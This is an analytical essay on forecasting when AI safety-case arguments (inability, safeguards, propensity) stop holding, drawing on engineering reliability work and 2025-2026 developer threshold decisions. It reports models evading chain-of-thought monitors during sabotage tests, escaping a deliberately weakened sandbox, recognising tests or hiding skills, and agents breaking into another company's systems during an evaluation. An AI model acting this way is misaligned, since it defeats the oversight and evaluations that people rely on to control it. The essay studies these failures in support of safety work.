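Engineers who certify safety-critical software face a similar problem. They sometimes support one claim with two separate arguments, which they call legs. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station did this for the software in its main protection system.

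In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) calculated how much an additional leg helps. In one example, each leg is a statistical test that gives 90% confidence in the claim if the test's assumptions are true. One assumption might be that the test conditions match real operation. Each leg's assumptions have a 10% chance of being false, in which case the calculation cautiously treats the claim as false. One leg therefore gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, confidence.

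With two legs, at least one has true assumptions unless both sets are false. If that happens with probability $q$, and two sound legs are no better than one, then

$$\text{confidence}=0.9\,(1-q)$$

| Chance that both legs' assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 1% (as with independence) | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% (always false together) | 81%, the same as with one leg |

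The 90% ceiling comes from the cautious assumption that a second sound leg adds nothing to the first. If two sound legs instead made the claim certain, confidence under independence would be 97.2%. Combining different kinds of evidence can help more. When one leg is a test and the other is a mathematical proof, each with a 10% chance of false assumptions, confidence is 98.1% if the two sets of assumptions are independent, but only 90%, the same as the proof alone, if they are always false together.

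Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that independence is realistic. If engineers discover that their tests did not represent real use, they have reason to suspect that they misunderstood the system in other ways, including in the specification behind the proof. Using different people may not solve this. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study which found that for more than a century, physicists around the world were overconfident about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light.

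It may be better to design one leg of the argument specifically to avoid the other's known weaknesses. That could make the two legs less likely to fail together than if they were independent, although the weaker assumptions this requires would probably need more supporting evidence. An AI developer might, for example, support an inability argument with evidence that doesn't depend on the model trying its best, such as a record of which data were not used to train it.

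*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines a testing leg and a proof leg that both support the claim that a safety system would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The testing leg assumes that the procedure for judging each result works, and the proof leg assumes that the specification is correct.

In their most favourable example, each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12, and using both reduced it to 0.045. But the probabilities in that example make the two assumptions unusually complementary. Both are false 10% of the time, whereas both would be false 17.5% of the time if they were independent. With everything else the same, the formula gives a doubt of about 0.07 if the assumptions are independent, and about 0.09 if both are false 25% of the time. In another of their examples, in which the assumptions tended to be false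 together, testing alone left a doubt of 0.074, and adding the proof only reduced it to 0.062.

### How good news can lower confidence

Adding an independent safety mechanism can't make a system less reliable if either mechanism alone is enough to prevent an accident. Littlewood and Wright found a case in which the same wasn't true of arguments, contrary to what they expected. A long series of tests without failures raised confidence in the claim from 80% to 99.96%, and a successful proof without the tests raised it from 80% to 96.6%. With both, confidence was 96.7%, lower than with the tests alone.

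A successful proof can also mean that the specification is wrong. In this example, the software almost certainly had some small fault, so it had only about a 1% chance of passing against a correct specification. The researchers assumed that it would always pass against an incorrect one. The pass was therefore strong evidence that the specification was incorrect, and raised the probability of this from 0.04% to 3.7%.

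Littlewood and Wright say that real experts may not hold beliefs like these, and they take no position on how often the effect occurs in practice. The reasoning still applies to AI evaluations, where a perfect record may only mean that the model recognised the tests or hid a skill. If a result looks too good, evaluators should therefore check the test before counting the result in the model's favour.

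### Whether capability points mean anything

The failure-date model treats points of capability as equal units, like degrees of temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI supports this. Scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. For example, someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4.

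He thinks the Epoch index has the same problem because its spacing depends on the S-shaped curve that converts benchmark scores into capability. He notes that a straight line with its ends cut off fits the data about as well, with each explaining around 86 to 87% of the variation, but it would change the distances between models. Time horizons have a natural unit, but treating minutes as a direct measure of capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so that single update would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

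Epoch AI accepts part of this. It says that a score means nothing by itself, but that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It adds that other things we care about need not rise in step with the index.

Despite the objection, it still makes sense to ask when an argument will fail. The date when capability passes a limit is the same whether we record capability in points, minutes or logarithms, provided we convert the limit too. The units matter when we extrapolate. Suppose a model's time horizon has grown from one hour to two in four months, and an argument will fail at 32 hours. If we extend the trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, the horizon keeps doubling every four months and the argument will fail in 16 months, but if we extend it as a straight line in hours, the horizon gains an hour every four months and the argument will fail in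 ten years.

The past record justifies the choice between these forecasts. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon because progress is roughly a straight line on that scale. Regular progress is enough for a forecast, and the points don't have to represent equal amounts of intelligence.

Part of the objection still stands. Lewis suggests that the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come partly from the tests, since many new benchmarks measured the kind of reasoning at which new models excelled. He says the data are consistent with this explanation but far from conclusive. If he is right, the 15-point rate partly reflects which tests people built.

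The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the limits, meaning the index scores at which a model could get past a given filter or complete an attack on a power company. Even an ideal scale of general capability would not supply these scores, and without them the formula can't produce a real date. Margins of 10 and 16 points should not go into a safety case without evidence of where the limits lie.

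### A separate indicator, margin and review date for each argument

Lewis recommends breaking broad questions into specific ones and using the evidence that bears on each. For the risk of AI cyberattacks, he lists incidents, insurance premiums, reported software flaws and results from cyber evaluations. The same approach suits a safety case, where each argument can have its own indicator, measured in units that suit it.

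| Argument | Possible indicator | Margin | Reason for an early review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Steps of a realistic simulated attack that the model completes with the best available tools | Essential steps it still can't complete | A new tool, or success at one of those steps |
| Safeguard | Hours that skilled testers need to get past the protections | Hours beyond what a likely attacker would spend | A new type of jailbreak |
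| Propensity | Rate of serious misconduct in realistic tests | Gap between the tolerated rate and the highest rate consistent with the results | A rise in test recognition |

Separate indicators also help the evaluator work out why an argument failed earlier or later than forecast. Suppose the inability argument in the illustration fails at month 4 instead of month 8. General capability may have risen twice as fast as expected, in which case the safeguard argument should fail after about 6.4 months. Or the model may have been 5 points better at the relevant skill than the evaluator thought, in which case the forecast for the safeguard argument remains 12.8 months. The evaluator can't tell from the failure alone which explanation is right, but might be able to by measuring the safeguards.

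The expected failure date is too late for a review, because by then the argument has a 50% chance of having failed. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that a proper assessment of risk requires a number for confidence in each claim. With such a number, the evaluator can set the review for the time when the chance of failure reaches a tolerated level. For a level of 10%, the formula is

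$$t_{\text{review}}=\frac{m_i-1.28\,\sigma_i}{r}$$

In the illustration, the inability argument would need a review after 2.9 months and the safeguard argument after 7.7. If the growth rate might double, the cautious choice is to review them after 1.4 and 3.8 months. Any new model should also trigger a review, since one release can use up several months of margin.

For catastrophic harms, the tolerated level may be far lower. At 0.1%, the multiplier is 3.09 instead of 1.28, so an argument with a standard deviation of 5 points needs a margin of at least 15.5 points. The inability argument would fall short today, and the safeguard argument would last about two weeks. These figures aren't precise, because a normal distribution is least reliable for such rare events, but they suggest that reducing uncertainty can help as much as increasing the margin. If better tests cut the standard deviation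 from 5 points to 2, the safeguard argument would meet the 0.1% standard for almost eight months.

The evaluator should also list the assumptions behind each argument and mark any that appear more than once. If two arguments both assume that the model tried its best or did not recognise the tests, multiplying their failure probabilities will understate the joint risk. Each shared assumption needs its own indicator and review date. If it proves false, every argument that relies on it needs an immediate review, however much margin that argument has left.

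## The order in which danger thresholds were reached in 2025 and 2026

Developers rarely publish the margins needed to forecast failure dates, but they do publish decisions about danger thresholds, the levels of ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a level called High and a more serious one called Critical. Anthropic's equivalent policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy. When a developer decides that a model has reached a threshold, or that it can't rule this out, it gives up the argument that the model is unable to cause the kind of harm the threshold covers.

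| Date | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI) | Not High in cybersecurity |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution; not High in AI self-improvement |
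| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical in cybersecurity |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Treated as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2); AI research threshold not reached |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | CB-2, the Tier 2 cyber threshold and the AI research threshold not reached |
| 10 November 2026 | No particular model (Anthropic) | AI research threshold reached, on expected progress |

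### Seven months between biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI's decisions suggest that these dangerous abilities are separate. It treated both ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. The inability argument for cyberattacks lasted longer. OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and expected its models to reach that threshold soon. *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* reports the same judgment for GPT-5.2-Codex. About seven months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity too, but still not in AI self-improvement.

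One rising ability could have produced the same gap. At 1.25 capability points a month, the rate in the failure-date illustration, it would gain just under 9 points in seven months, so it would have crossed the two thresholds in this order and seven months apart if the biology threshold was that much lower. The biology threshold may well have been lower. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe harm. In cybersecurity, the warning signs for High concern the potential to remove bottlenecks from large-scale cyber operations, according to *Model Evaluation*, a test of GPT-5.3-Codex by the outside security company Irregular. Nobody has a common unit for comparing these two kinds of help.

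OpenAI also made all three of its High decisions as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Irregular found GPT-5.3-Codex strong at narrow tasks, such as explaining a flaw or spotting a badly configured system, but weak at long-range planning, adapting to a changing situation and working out how to avoid detection. The model completed none of the scenarios in the CyScenarioBench test.

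An inability argument fails as soon as the developer can no longer support it, so the date of a precautionary decision is the one that matters for a safety case. But that date is a poor guide to when the model gained the ability. OpenAI may have given up the inability argument for biology earlier than the one for cybersecurity because it was less willing to be wrong about a biological weapon than about a hacked network.

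### Two developers, two cyber thresholds

The Critical decision about Astra rests on much stronger evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. Twenty-five days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level.

A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

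Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, and it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

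In expert-led assessments, Astra also built an attack that escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These results leave little doubt that Astra is dangerous in the wrong hands. However, they cover only browser software and one operating system, and the first condition refers to "many" critical systems, so the decision still involved some extrapolation.

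By contrast, Anthropic holds that Mythos 5.2 has not reached the company's Tier 2 cyber threshold, which requires a model to run operations completely by itself, develop novel ways to attack, and adapt to keep its access, according to the commentator Zvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A model must have all of these abilities to reach Anthropic's threshold, while meeting either of OpenAI's two conditions is enough to reach OpenAI's.

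Mythos 5.2 is a capable hacker. Zvi reports that it scores close to the maximum on ExploitBench. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 published flaws in one test. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that the model roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searching for flaws.

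Astra and an Anthropic model both have top scores on ExploitBench, but only Astra has reached its developer's cyber threshold. Astra may be better at skills the test leaves out, such as running a whole operation, or Anthropic may have set a higher threshold. Comparing dates between the two companies can't distinguish between these explanations.

### One weakness that still limits biological risk

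Anthropic's tests of whether a model could help develop a novel weapon give the clearest sign that abilities matter separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains that the model still had several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying for CB-2 in an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses mean that the model cannot easily replace scarce human experts.

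Mythos 5.2 had a similar problem in a later exercise, according to passages Zvi quotes from its system card. Teams had 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5.

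But no report in this series of exercises has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and running computational analysis, but poor at judging which ideas were really new and which technical details mattered.

This is how an inability argument should work for a model with uneven capabilities. The time saved rose by almost 80% from one model to the next, but the argument still held because the plans were not feasible. A single improvement in scientific judgment could remove much of the remaining protection.

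Human partners didn't make up for the weakness. Even the best report, from a team of bacteriophage experts, was not a feasible plan. But a serious attacker would have far more than 16 hours. Some of the teams' difficulties came from the product and its tools, not necessarily the model, and an attacker could fix those. Zvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but objects that it is unclear what score would have changed the decision.

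### A threshold reached on a forecast

AI research is a danger domain because a model that speeds up its own developer's work could leave less time to prepare for more capable successors. Anthropic checks, among other measures, whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development. It found no such doubling in September 2026, and its outside testers agreed.

Six weeks later, the figures were closer to the threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation by METR, which published its results on 5 November. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute.

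Anthropic's own estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Zvi notes that 32 of 100 repeated calculations gave a value of 2 or more, and argues that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as reached. However, 1.88 measures the whole acceleration, while the threshold applies only to the part that AI causes. If AI caused two thirds of the extra 0.88, its share by itself would give a rate of about 1.6.

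The day after releasing the model, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies when the company observes or expects enough acceleration, and it now expected this from future models. No new test result caused the change, so the date in the table records a forecast. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic's models had already crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration".

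The estimate also depends on which models are included. According to Zvi, adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains updated thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons, so "not reached" may not mean the same thing before and after that month.

Developers also assess themselves against these thresholds, and outsiders don't always accept the result. In May, METR (2026) judged that the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing of a survey of model use.

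METR's November findings show why such surveys are little help in estimating a company's progress. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's measured progress had not quite doubled. Both figures could be accurate, because progress also depends on things like computing power.

### Safeguards that improved and weakened together

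OpenAI's safeguards against malicious users improved while it was losing its inability argument for cyberattacks. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was partly a response to the danger, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the protections.

The two arguments moved in opposite directions because greater capability weakened the inability argument and led the developer to strengthen the safeguards. An evaluator who looked only at the trends would miss this link. It might not hold next time, for example if a model gained the same abilities faster than its developer could improve the filters.

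When tested without the additional safeguards used in Anthropic's products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic tested as coding and computer-use agents. To compensate, Anthropic temporarily made its jailbreak filters more cautious, which also blocked more harmless requests.

Protection against the model itself is harder to repair in this way. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, for signs of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI reports that this reasoning has become harder to monitor. Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

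These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra could do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It has also extended this monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, though the written evidence the monitors read is less complete than before.

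Monitoring of this kind relies on an inability, because it works only if a model can't keep its plans out of its written reasoning. Astra is better at both attacking software and controlling what it writes, which makes it the best example in the record of one model weakening an inability argument and a safeguard argument together. But OpenAI's results don't establish that the two improvements had the same source. Astra could have become better at hacking through practice with code, and less revealing in its reasoning through some other part of its training.

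### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has also become slightly less confident that its models would not try to cause serious harm. In its system cards, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected the rating in the summary of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 card from "low" to "very low". A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described Fable 5's risk as very low.

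The rating had risen to "low" by the August risk report. Anthropic cites that report in its card for Opus 5.5, so the rating changed before that model's release. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November.

Yet in one of Anthropic's tests, the newer models behaved much better. The company gave them more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. Help Net Security reports how often each model used passwords or files from outside:

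| Model | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5, which Anthropic had rated "very low", escaped about 12 times as often as Mythos 5.2, which it rated "low". The ratings and escape rates conflict less than they appear to, because each rating is an overall judgment rather than a score on this one test. In addition, the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, included suspicions of being in a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic accepts that this makes the two models' behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

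### One advance that weakened several claims

Anthropic's August risk report shows how the three kinds of argument fit together in practice. Its case about misalignment consists of eight claims. Claim 1 is an inability argument that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them act against the company unnoticed. Claims 2 to 4 are mostly about propensity, for example that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Claims 5 and 6 are safeguard arguments that monitoring and other measures would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave.

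Anthropic updated this case for Mythos 5.2 instead of writing a new one. According to Zvi's summary, the model has stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors, but not strong enough to defeat Claim 1. Advances in capability also weakened parts of Claims 3 and 4. One part uses Anthropic's alignment assessment to argue that hidden misalignment is unlikely, but that assessment is less informative if the model is better at concealing things. Anthropic treated the safeguard claims as unchanged and considered its other evidence still sufficient to support Claims 3 and 4.

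By Anthropic's own judgment, then, the capability gains of one release weakened its inability and propensity arguments at once. This is direct evidence of a common cause, and it is stronger than matching dates would be because it concerns one model and one safety case. But it is evidence of only a small shared effect, since none of the claims failed.

Zvi thinks the method of updating is a risk, because a developer can dismiss each small change and keep relying on an argument long after it stopped being credible. If an argument starts with a margin of 10 points and each release removes 3, no single release looks alarming, but the argument fails at the fourth. An evaluator should therefore ask how much margin is left, not only how much the latest release removed.

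### Separate abilities or a common cause

The gap between biology and cybersecurity at OpenAI is some evidence that the abilities are separate, as is the weak scientific judgment that still holds Anthropic's models below CB-2. But events in the late summer of 2026 may point to a common cause. All three kinds of argument weakened between 24 July and 3 September, when Anthropic raised its misalignment rating and OpenAI declared Astra Critical and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor.

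The cluster is less impressive when sorted by model:

| Argument | GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5.2, compared with Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Failed for cyberattacks | Thresholds held at release, but covert capabilities grew |
| Safeguards against users | Stronger | Equally robust in the public version, according to Anthropic |
| Safeguards against the model | Written reasoning harder to monitor | Claims unchanged |
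| Propensity | Better behaviour in tests, but more awareness of being tested | Better behaviour in the sandbox, but more suspicion of being tested |

Neither model lost all three arguments. The impression of a general collapse comes partly from adding one company's bad news to another's.

OpenAI also had a new reason to look harder for problems after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and designed new tests based on the incident. Such incidents can make several safety arguments look weaker at once, even if the models have not changed. But they still depend on capability, because a less capable model could not have broken in.

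The order in which models reached the three thresholds can't by itself show whether more than one ability was involved, because a single rising ability could produce any of the six possible orders, depending on how high each threshold is. It would be more informative if one model reached the biology threshold but not the cyber one, and another reached the cyber threshold but not the biology one. A single ability could not explain that result if both thresholds stayed fixed and the tests were accurate.

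OpenAI's record contains no reversal of this kind. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High only in biology and chemistry, and later rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in both biology and cybersecurity. This order fits a single ability crossing a lower threshold and then a higher one, but it supports that explanation only weakly, because OpenAI has little reason to withdraw a precautionary rating from its next model unless it can show that the new model is less capable. Outsiders would be much more likely to detect a reversal if a developer ran the same tests on every release and published the scores, including those below the threshold.
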